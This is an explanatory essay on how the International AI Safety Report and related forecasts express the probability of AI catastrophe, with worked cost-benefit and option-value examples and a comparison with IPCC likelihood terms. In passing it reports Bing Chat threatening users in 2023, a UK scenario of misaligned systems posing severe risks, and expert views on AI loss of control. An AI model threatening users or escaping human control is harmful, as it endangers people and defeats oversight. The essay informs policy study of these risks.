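Bengio and colleagues also extended some measured trends. In 2025, AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and this length had doubled roughly every seven months. If *t* is the number of months since December 2025, the trend gives

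length = 30 minutes × 2^(*t*/7)

By January 2030, after 49 months, the task length would be 64 hours, or eight working days. The Report therefore projects tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continues, but it gives no probability that the trend will continue.

Its projection for computing power is inconsistent. The computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 according to the section's key points, but roughly 3,000-fold according to the main text. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, with the first probably covering three years (5³ = 125) and the second five (5⁵ = 3,125).

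### The OECD's four scenarios

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | is a useful assistant that can operate a computer but struggles to learn new skills | the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
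| Progress continues | completes many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios come with explanations of how each might happen. Progress could stall if larger training runs bring smaller gains or investors pull out, and it could accelerate if AI contributes more and more to its own development.

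Bengio and colleagues called all four scenarios plausible but gave none of them a probability. They wrote that there was little consensus among experts about which was most likely. Nothing in the text supports assigning each a 25% chance. Like "implausible" and "likely" in the earlier editions, "plausible" has no defined probability range.

The OECD's work was not fully independent of the Report either. Its *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) acknowledges both of the Report's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and lists Bengio among the outside experts who contributed. The two documents therefore can't count as separate confirmations that the four scenarios are plausible.

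The Forecasting Research Institute did publish a number for one of its own scenarios, but readers mistook it for a probability. Wladawsky-Berger reported that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030. A reader pointed out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, that the panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario. An expert who felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23%, while thinking it almost impossible that most of the panel would choose it. The institute corrected its wording.

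A later survey better indicates how likely experts considered the OECD's fastest scenario. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel estimated when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. The definition differs somewhat from the OECD's, but most of these experts evidently put the chance of something like the fastest scenario by 2030 below 50%. They answered in April and May 2026, too late for the Report.

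The OECD's scenarios, as the Report presents them, describe AI capabilities and their causes but not the harms that could result. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers both capabilities and harms. In its "Take-Off" scenario, AI progress accelerates sharply, the economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs, and misaligned systems pose severe risks while competitors neglect safety.

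### Percentages in the sections on risk

The 2026 Report's sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control contain no numerical probability of harm. The first two contain many other percentages. In one cybersecurity competition, for example, an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. An AI company reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Both figures describe what AI did in a particular case, not the chance of a disastrous attack.

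The cyberattack section also uses likelihood words, but about the past. Bengio and colleagues judged it "very likely" that AI had contributed to a recent rise in phishing and deepfakes. They didn't say what range of probabilities "very likely" covers.

Most of the percentages in the section on biological weapons compare AI with experts or count software tools. One study found that 23% of the best AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and another found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

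The 2026 key points on loss of control describe two opinions. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" because of how severe they could be. The 2025 report described a separate group who considered loss of control likely. The new wording could include those experts, but it could also describe someone who puts the chance at 1%.

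Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues cited contain probabilities of harm. Two are surveys of catastrophe probabilities, whose figures the Report omits. In another, METR's pilot study, experts and superforecasters estimated the probabilities of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within one year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

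The Report quotes METR's figures for the pace of research but leaves these out. Some caution was reasonable, since a doubling of energy use isn't necessarily harmful and METR itself warned that some of its averages were fragile. But the figures the Report does quote came from the same 18 people, so sample size can't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that Bengio and colleagues cited the pilot in a section about capabilities, where the extreme events would have been off topic. They may also have trusted the capability forecasts more.

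### Why capabilities are easier to forecast

Forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right about a capability. A prediction about FrontierMath scores in 2027 has a deadline, and anyone with access to the problems can repeat the test. There are also enough such questions to build a track record for each forecaster, which nobody can do for human extinction. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believed about other topics.

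The Brier score shows how such a record separates forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, the scores are

- (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04 for a forecaster who said 81%
- (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 for one who said 60%
- (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 for one who said 30%.

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but differences in scores over dozens of questions would be better evidence.

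Forecasters can also extrapolate from past trends. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had grown steadily for six years, so even someone who knew nothing else could have made a forecast by assuming that growth would continue. Loss of control in the Report's sense has never happened, so forecasters have no past trend to extrapolate.

But a forecast that is easy to check can still be wrong. The institute reported that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. Bengio and colleagues warned that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain particular abilities, because some appear suddenly. For instance, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

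Some capability questions don't have an agreed test either. Under METR's definition, a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the economic value of different models to decide whether effective compute has grown enough. Two such panels could reach different decisions, and any scores based on those decisions would then differ too.

### The record so far

AI has improved at software tasks faster than the Report projected. On the seven-month trend, AI would reach eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate in about April 2028. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. 4o4 AI's *MirrorCode* noted that METR and the research group Epoch AI have also published preliminary evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that take people weeks. This evidence doesn't establish an 80% success rate, so nobody can calculate exactly how far ahead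 of the trend AI is.

In the OECD's scenario of stalled progress, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. Leading models already exceed that level, so this part of the scenario now looks too pessimistic. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

The mathematics forecast for 2027 has not reached its deadline. The forecast on the pace of research runs to the end of 2028 and the electricity forecast to the end of 2030, so it is too early to score either.

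This early record probably makes the forecasters look more cautious than they were. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered "yes" as soon as it happens, but can't be answered "no" until 2030 is over. Anyone checking the results in 2026 will therefore count the events that came early but not the predicted events that will fail to happen by the deadline. The underestimates on the three older tests are better evidence of excessive caution.

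### From a capability to a catastrophe

Even a perfect capability forecast would leave most of the work undone. For a catastrophe in which someone misuses AI, or an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, a rough calculation would be

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(it works in practice) × P(harmful use) × P(defences fail) × P(the harm becomes catastrophic)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A capability forecast helps mainly with the first term.

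There is good evidence that the second term can be well below 100%. Bengio and colleagues cited a 2025 study in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them more productive when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Newer models may well do better, but the study shows how far a test score can mislead people. Forecasters can also agree about future scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who have very different expectations about when AI will match people. A crucial reason is that they disagree about how much the tests reveal.

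The later terms depend on people as much as on AI. AI's ability to find software vulnerabilities helps attackers break in, but it also helps defenders fix the flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues were uncertain who would benefit more. On the last term, members of the institute's panel disagreed in 2026 about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one could happen.

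Suppose an analyst can say only that each of the five terms lies between 10% and 90%. Their product then lies between 0.001% and 59%. If a perfect forecast showed that the capability was certain to arrive, the first term would be 100% and the range 0.01% to 66%, which is hardly more useful to a policymaker.

METR's pilot study found this problem among real forecasters. The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on how likely a threefold acceleration was, assuming that AI could outperform researchers on month-long projects. But they still disagreed widely about the extreme events, even when METR told them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took the threefold acceleration to mean that AI would match human abilities in general, and expected huge changes in energy use to follow. The superforecasters doubted this and expected physical barriers and human intervention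 to prevent disasters.

Some kinds of harm are much easier to forecast. The FBI publishes annual losses from cyber-enabled crime, which roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. In its 2026 survey of major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict these losses for 2031. The median expert forecast was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can later check those forecasts against the FBI's figures, but no agency publishes an annual count of cases in which people lost control of AI.

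## How policymakers are asked to decide without a probability

A policymaker who has read the 2026 capability forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and when. This is the evidence dilemma behind the Report's narrower scope in 2026. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even unable to reduce the risk if AI capabilities improve suddenly. Its example of a fast-moving risk is students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

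In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma with a different emphasis, warning that acting too early could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm, and that waiting could leave society vulnerable. An early measure is unnecessary if the danger was never real, ineffective if the danger was real but the measure did little about it, and harmful if its side effects outweigh its benefits. Only whether a measure is necessary depends directly on the probability of a catastrophe, so a policymaker with a perfect estimate of that probability could still choose a useless measure.

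The explanation of the dilemma also changed. The 2025 International AI Safety Report attributed it to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress. The 2026 report added gaps in scientific understanding and information that companies have about their own systems but don't disclose. Governments can require companies to disclose more, and much of the debate described below is about whether they should.

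The Report leaves its readers to estimate most of the quantities they need for a decision. The 2025 edition gives no probability of catastrophe and treats the benefits of general-purpose AI as outside its scope, although a government that restricts AI gives up some of those benefits. Bengio and the writing group wrote that policymakers must choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" for risks that remain ambiguous. They also noted that risk management guidance often recommends starting with the most probable or most damaging risks, but it isn't always clear which ones those are.

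### Triggers and safety cases

The 2025 Report names two kinds of policy that may reduce the dilemma. Companies and governments can decide in advance what measures to take if new evidence of a risk appears, or governments can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a new model.

An advance decision of this kind is usually an *if-then commitment*. For example, one company promised to add several layers of defences as soon as it found that a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. The company can act on this commitment without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

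But someone had to choose the trigger, which required a judgement about risk. The company pays for precautions against harmless models if the trigger is too sensitive, and takes precautions too late if it isn't sensitive enough. The choice is especially hard for loss of control, where it still depends on a probability. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it remains difficult to assess when models would be "sufficiently likely to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation".

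A trigger also relies on tests that can miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a test detects the capability in 70% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. An expert who believed there was a 10% chance that a model had the capability should, after a clean test, still put the chance at

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

An expert who started at 50% should lower that probability to about 23% after the same test. The experts could reasonably disagree about whether to release the model, even though they accept the same evidence and the trigger condition has not been met.

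In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which contain if-then commitments. Under Meta's framework, for example, the company would not release a model that reaches its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reaches "critical". Some frameworks contain numerical triggers, but these are scores on capability tests, not limits on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and a study cited in the 2026 Report found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

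Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it puts the burden of proof on them. The developer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already have to do this. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer is not allowed to release the model, so the government doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to prevent the release.

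The regulator still has to define "acceptably safe". In nuclear power, some regulators require operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. Bengio and the writing group saw an advantage in this approach because a publicly accountable body decides how much risk is acceptable and outsiders can see the limit. They added that the approach is not yet typical for general-purpose AI, whose risks are much harder to quantify.

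A developer could avoid the calculation by arguing that its model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even with plenty of computing power on unmonitored servers. This argument suits weak models but becomes difficult for more capable ones, because computer scientists cannot yet guarantee that a system will never do a particular thing. The UN's scientific panel on AI has said something similar about catastrophic harm. Requiring a guarantee would in effect ban the more capable models, so a regulator who allowed them would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, which is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

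Safety cases can also omit important risks. One proposed remedy is for outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", which the regulator would read alongside the developer's argument.

### How high the probability has to be

A policymaker often needs less than an exact probability. Suppose that a measure costs *C* and reduces the probability *p* of a harm *H* by a fraction *r*. Its expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *H*, so under the standard rule of cost-benefit analysis the measure is worth taking when

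*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold. For illustration, let the catastrophe cost $10 trillion, which is less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output, and compare two measures that would each halve its probability. The threshold for a $10 billion measure is

$10 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

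For a $400 billion measure, the threshold is 8%. The table applies both thresholds to the five invented experts from the discussion of averages and to the three ways of pooling their answers.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of halving it | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | no | no |
| 1% | $50 billion | yes | no |
| 5% | $250 billion | yes | no |
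| 10% | $500 billion | yes | yes |
| 50% | $2,500 billion | yes | yes |
| Mean, 13.2% | $660 billion | yes | yes |
| Median, 5% | $250 billion | yes | no |
| Geometric mean of odds, 2.2% | $110 billion | yes | no |

Four of the five experts favour the cheap measure, and every pooling rule gives the same result. Those four disagree about whether the probability is 1% or 50%, but the decision is the same either way. The experts split three to two against the expensive measure, and the decision depends on the pooling rule. A policymaker who uses the mean would spend the $400 billion, while one who uses the median or the geometric mean of odds would not.

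The Report's description of expert opinion may therefore be enough to decide on cheap measures. Suppose a policymaker takes "likely" to mean 50% and, to be cautious about spending, treats everybody else's probability as zero. The $10 billion measure is then worth taking if the experts who consider loss of control likely have more than a 0.4% chance of being right. Most readers of the 2025 Report would probably put the chance above that. For the $400 billion measure, the chance would have to exceed 16%, and the Report gives readers little basis for judging whether it does.

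The other numbers in the formula can matter as much as the probability. If the cheap measure reduces the probability by one-eightieth instead of half, its threshold rises from 0.2% to 8%, the same as for the expensive measure. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world is still limited, so *r* may be nearly as uncertain as *p*.

Human extinction is difficult to include in the formula. Someone who considers it infinitely bad gets a threshold of zero and would have to approve any measure with the slightest chance of helping, whatever its drawbacks. Anyone who instead treats the loss as finite has to choose a value for it and defend that choice.

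### The value of waiting

Under the threshold rule, a government chooses between acting now and never acting. In practice, it can also wait for better evidence and decide later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open *option value*.

Suppose AI is either dangerous, with a 50% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe if nobody acts, or safe, with no chance of it. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous would put the overall probability of catastrophe at 5%, the same as the median of the five experts' estimates. The government could wait two years for a free study that will show whether AI is dangerous.

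If the government buys the $400 billion measure now, the expected benefit is $250 billion, so it loses $150 billion on average. If it waits, it spends the money only in the dangerous case, where halving the probability is worth $2,500 billion. The expected net benefit of waiting, in billions of dollars, is

0.1 × (2,500 − 400) = 210

This assumes that the measure will still work after two years. Let *d* be the chance that, in the dangerous case, the evidence comes too late for the measure to help. The value of waiting then falls to 210 × (1 − *d*). The table compares the choices for different measures and probabilities.

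| Measure and overall probability | Net benefit of acting now | Net benefit of waiting, if it is never too late | Acting now is better if *d* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, 5% | $240 billion | $249 billion | about 4% |
| $400 billion, 5% | −$150 billion | $210 billion | no value of *d* |
| $400 billion, 13.2% | $260 billion | $554 billion | about 53% |

If the probability is 13.2%, the mean of the five experts' answers, the expensive measure passes the threshold test. The government should still wait for the evidence, though, unless it is more likely than not to come too late. Delaying the cheap measure saves at most $9 billion on average, so even a small chance of irreversible harm is a good reason to act immediately.

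In reality, nobody knows *d* either, but the 2026 Report gives some reasons to think it could be substantial. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even if the developer keeps control of the model, a flaw in a popular system can quickly affect huge numbers of people. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch.

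Some policy mistakes are also hard to undo, which increases the value of waiting. If a government builds an agency around the wrong test, the agency may keep using it for years. Bengio and colleagues warned about this entrenchment. Irreversibility therefore favors acting early only if the possible harm would be harder to reverse than the policy.

For open-weight models, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to postpone the release rather than the precautions, because a developer can publish the weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. However, delay also means that fewer outside researchers can look for flaws in the model or build on it.

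### Rules that need no probability

A policymaker who distrusts every available probability estimate can use a decision rule that doesn't require one, such as *minimax regret*. For each scenario, the policymaker works out each choice's regret, which is how much worse it would be than the best choice in that scenario. The policymaker then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

Take the $400 billion measure and two scenarios. In one, a catastrophe occurs and the measure would halve the $10 trillion loss. In the other, nothing happens. The largest regrets are

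- $4.6 trillion for doing nothing, if the catastrophe occurs
- $0.4 trillion for acting, if it doesn't.

The rule therefore favors acting, as it would for any measure of this kind that costs less than $2.5 trillion. The cost-benefit rule has the same cutoff for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, as the most worried of the five experts does. So a policymaker who adopts minimax regret to avoid the dispute about probability ends up acting as if that expert were right.

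The answer also depends heavily on which scenarios the policymaker includes. Suppose a critic adds a scenario in which the measure delays medical research worth $20 trillion. Acting now would then have a possible regret of $20.4 trillion, so under the rule the policymaker should do nothing, however far-fetched the new scenario is. To exclude it, the policymaker would have to say it is too improbable to count, which is the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

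*Maximin*, a more cautious rule, compares choices only by their worst outcomes. In the example with two scenarios, it would justify spending up to $5 trillion. A related problem is that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid both a technology and a ban on it, if each might cause a catastrophe.

Policymakers can also look for measures that would be worthwhile even if no catastrophe threatened. If a measure brings other benefits worth *B*, the threshold becomes (*C* − *B*) / (*r* × *H*), which falls to zero once those benefits cover the cost. Some measures that the 2026 Report discusses under societal resilience might qualify. Stronger protection for critical infrastructure would help against ordinary cyberattacks, and tools that detect AI-generated content would help against scams. But this approach cannot justify an expensive measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe,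 and people disagree most about such measures.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Several contributors to the Report have argued publicly about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal" policy should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Bommasani was in the writing group for both full editions, and the co-authors included Narayanan.

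Stephen Casper, another member of the writing group, criticised that position with two colleagues in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). They accepted that evidence is indispensable but argued that setting too high a standard for it makes it harder to obtain. For instance, companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth flight, and according to Casper and his colleagues, this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

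They distinguished between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argued that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 goals for such regulation, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 and the UK only one, by setting up its AI institute.

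Calculating the value of waiting supports their argument. At a probability of 5%, a government without further information should reject the $400 billion measure and gain nothing. A study that settled the question in time would raise its expected net benefit to $210 billion. So a reporting requirement that cost $10 billion would be worthwhile even if it had only a 5% chance of settling the question in time. Waiting has this value only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime.

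Process regulation still burdens developers. Casper and colleagues replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most burdensome items on their list, such as risk assessments. That answers the objection only for the largest companies. A government could exempt smaller developers by applying the rules only to models trained with a lot of computing power. Casper and colleagues defended such thresholds, arguing that a badly placed one would merely cause some unnecessary paperwork, but it could also miss dangerous models. The 2026 Report notes that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a threshold based on training would not capture.

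Another objection is that reporting rules could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues answered that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers that it was needed, and that a democracy should not be shielded from such information.

Casper and colleagues' historical argument is less convincing. They compared calls for more evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and quoted a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that action on smoking should wait for "reasonably positive evidence". But the feared harm turned out to be real in both cases, so they show how harmful delay can be when a warning is correct, not how often warnings about new technologies are correct. Casper and colleagues also criticised five authors of the 2024 article for not disclosing their ties to companies. This is a fair complaint about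 transparency, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

Since then, the two sides have moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues), published in *Science* in July 2025, argued that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that policymakers can treat expert disagreement as a reason to generate it faster. Under this approach, the Report's description of divided opinion would be a reason to commission tests and require disclosure. Stanford HAI's article about the paper, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, called the Report a starting point and urged policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

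California's policy followed a similar course. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request, counted simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions as evidence, along with observed harms. Later that year, California passed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators could support these requirements, which largely regulate process, without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe.

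Expensive restrictions remain in dispute, partly because "a high evidentiary standard" can mean that the probability must be high, which agrees with the threshold rule when a measure costs a lot. It can also mean that the evidence for the probability must be strong. A well-supported 1% would justify the $10 billion measure but not the $400 billion one, while a poorly supported 20% would exceed both thresholds. Weak evidence can still be a reason to wait, because a poorly supported estimate is more likely to change. It also makes a restriction harder to justify to the people who bear its cost, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using probabilities of extinction.

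Casper and colleagues did not specify how much evidence would justify substantive regulation. If governments adopted all 15 of their proposals and the resulting reports were still ambiguous, policymakers would again have to decide whether to impose an expensive restriction, and how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the expense.

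## How the climate panel and the UN panel on AI report likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a table that defines terms such as "likely", so governments considering an expensive climate measure can look up what scientists mean. The International AI Safety Report has no such table for its readers.

The IPCC took several attempts to get its authors to report uncertainty consistently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), one working group in the fourth assessment mostly reported likelihoods, while another mixed them with a separate measure called confidence. In July 2010, IPCC scientists met in California to agree on common rules for the groups.

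### Confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave authors two measures of certainty.

*Confidence* describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high" confidence. These levels are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not correspond to a percentage.

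*Likelihood* is a probability expressed in words, which authors take from this table:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Two forecasters could both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% but have different confidence in that figure, if one ran a good weather model and the other glanced at the sky. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is. The 2026 Report calls the likelihood of loss of control "uncertain", which a reader could take to mean either that the evidence is thin or that the chance is middling.

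The ranges overlap, and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors would normally choose the stronger term. If they have enough information, they should give a numerical range or a full probability distribution instead of a word.

On this scale, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction by 2100 would be "exceptionally unlikely", and the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers would be "very unlikely". The mean answer to the same question, 16.2%, would be "unlikely".

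The scale is too coarse at the bottom for some decisions about catastrophes. In the previous section's example, an expert who puts the probability at 0.01% should reject the $10 billion measure and one who puts it at 1% should accept it, but both would write "exceptionally unlikely".

### Whether the climate rules would have allowed a probability

Under the guidance, authors should assign a likelihood to an event only if they have high or very high confidence in it. But they may leave out the confidence level if it is high, which suggests that they can sometimes give a likelihood with lower confidence as long as they say so. They may also quantify a finding "when possible" if it has robust evidence or high agreement but not both.

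If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, however, authors should report only those two ratings. Loss of control seems to belong in this category, because the evidence is mostly indirect and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. When a process is poorly understood, Mastrandrea and colleagues also asked authors to explain the factors that govern it. The 2025 Report did this when it explained that the likelihood depends on AI systems' capabilities and how the systems would use them.

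The IPCC's rules would therefore probably not have allowed a single probability of loss of control. This weakens the argument that the Report should have given one because climate scientists give probabilities.

Under the guidance, probabilities can be based on formal surveys of experts, but authors should have high confidence in the result. They could hardly have had that confidence in the 2023 survey as a measure of the risk, because the answers depended so heavily on the wording of the question. But they could have been highly confident that AI researchers disagree, and they could have shown the spread of answers as evidence.

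The climate panel's rules would have allowed the report to say more about the AI systems that existed when each edition came out. In 2024, Bengio and the writing group reported broad agreement that the systems of the time posed no significant risk of loss of control. Under the rules, high agreement is enough for authors to state a confidence level, or a likelihood where they can. "Appears negligible" could reasonably have been translated as "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", although a 1% chance of a catastrophe is far from negligible.

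A defined scale would also have clarified the 2025 Report's conditional judgement that dangerous capabilities are "unlikely" within several years unless progress is extremely rapid. With the IPCC's definition, "unlikely" means a probability *u* between 0% and 33%. In the earlier calculation for an expert who considers active loss of control more likely than not, the probability of extremely rapid progress, *q*, must then satisfy

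*q* > (0.5 − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

The right-hand side is 50% if *u* is 0% and about 25% if *u* is 33%. So even without an estimate of the final risk, a reader would know that this expert must put the chance of extremely rapid progress above 25%.

The Report departs most clearly from the IPCC's rules in how it documents its judgements. IPCC authors must provide a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. Bengio and the writing group gave none for their sentence about three camps of experts.

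Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier editions. They suggested that each author write down a personal assessment before the group discusses the question. Bengio could have asked his writers to do this as a check on their wording, without publishing any new estimate, but there is no public record of whether he did.

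### How readers interpret the words

Defining a word does not ensure that readers use the definition. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, tested this with two colleagues in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They gave sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers, according to DeSmog, a website about climate misinformation. In one sentence, the IPCC called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy precipitation would keep becoming more frequent. The volunteers stated the probability that each sentence conveyed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions.

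A larger experiment followed. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability that they thought each statement could represent. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported the results for SciDev.Net, a science news site:

| What participants saw | Share who understood the IPCC's meaning |
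|---|---|
| Words without figures beside them | 27% |
| Words with figures beside them | 40% |

Most people took the IPCC's high and low probabilities to be closer to 50% than it meant. Adding numbers increased the share of correct answers by almost half, but most participants still answered incorrectly, even with the answer in front of them. Budescu told SciDev.Net that people may have let their own opinion about the event influence their answers.

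For a risk like AI catastrophe, this pull would mostly lead readers to overestimate the danger, because many of the published estimates are low. Suppose writers use "very unlikely" to mean 5% and a reader takes it to mean 20%. The $400 billion measure in the previous section's example was worth taking only if the probability was above 8%, so the reader would approve it even though the writers' own figure did not justify it.

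Context also changes what the words mean to people. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes research in which people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because it rains more often in London. Context also affects how people put numbers into words. When researchers told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria, they described that chance differently depending on whether they thought the destination was Calcutta or Honolulu.

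Readers don't know of a past rate of loss of control to compare against, so they are likely to rely on their general impression of AI. Someone who thinks of chatbots that make silly mistakes and someone who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers could interpret "modest-likelihood" very differently.

*Lost in Translation?* cites earlier research that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a severe outcome than a more neutral one. A "modest" chance of losing control of AI may therefore sound larger than a "modest" chance of a delayed train. The paper also found that Chinese and British readers interpret the IPCC's terms differently, which is a problem for any report that governments will read in translation.

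Budescu and colleagues tested how members of the public interpret statements about climate change. Officials who read scientific assessments for their work may do better. But nobody could run the same test on the AI Report's terms. An experimenter can mark an answer for "very likely" right or wrong because the IPCC has defined the term, but the AI Report doesn't define "modest-likelihood", so neither 3% nor 30% would be a wrong answer.

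Budescu (2016), in advice for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, recommended printing a numerical range next to each term and letting authors narrow the range when their data allow it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, an author with good data could write "likely (65–75%)".

A range can hide whether experts disagree. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* gives the example of a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. All the experts might consider anything in that range possible, or some might be sure of 0.1 and others of 0.9. The Report's sentence about three camps at least shows that the experts disagree. A sentence could show the disagreement and also give numbers by stating a range for each camp, such as "some experts put the chance below 1%, others above 50%".

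### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

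The UN panel's members serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Two are from the United States, even though the US government declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

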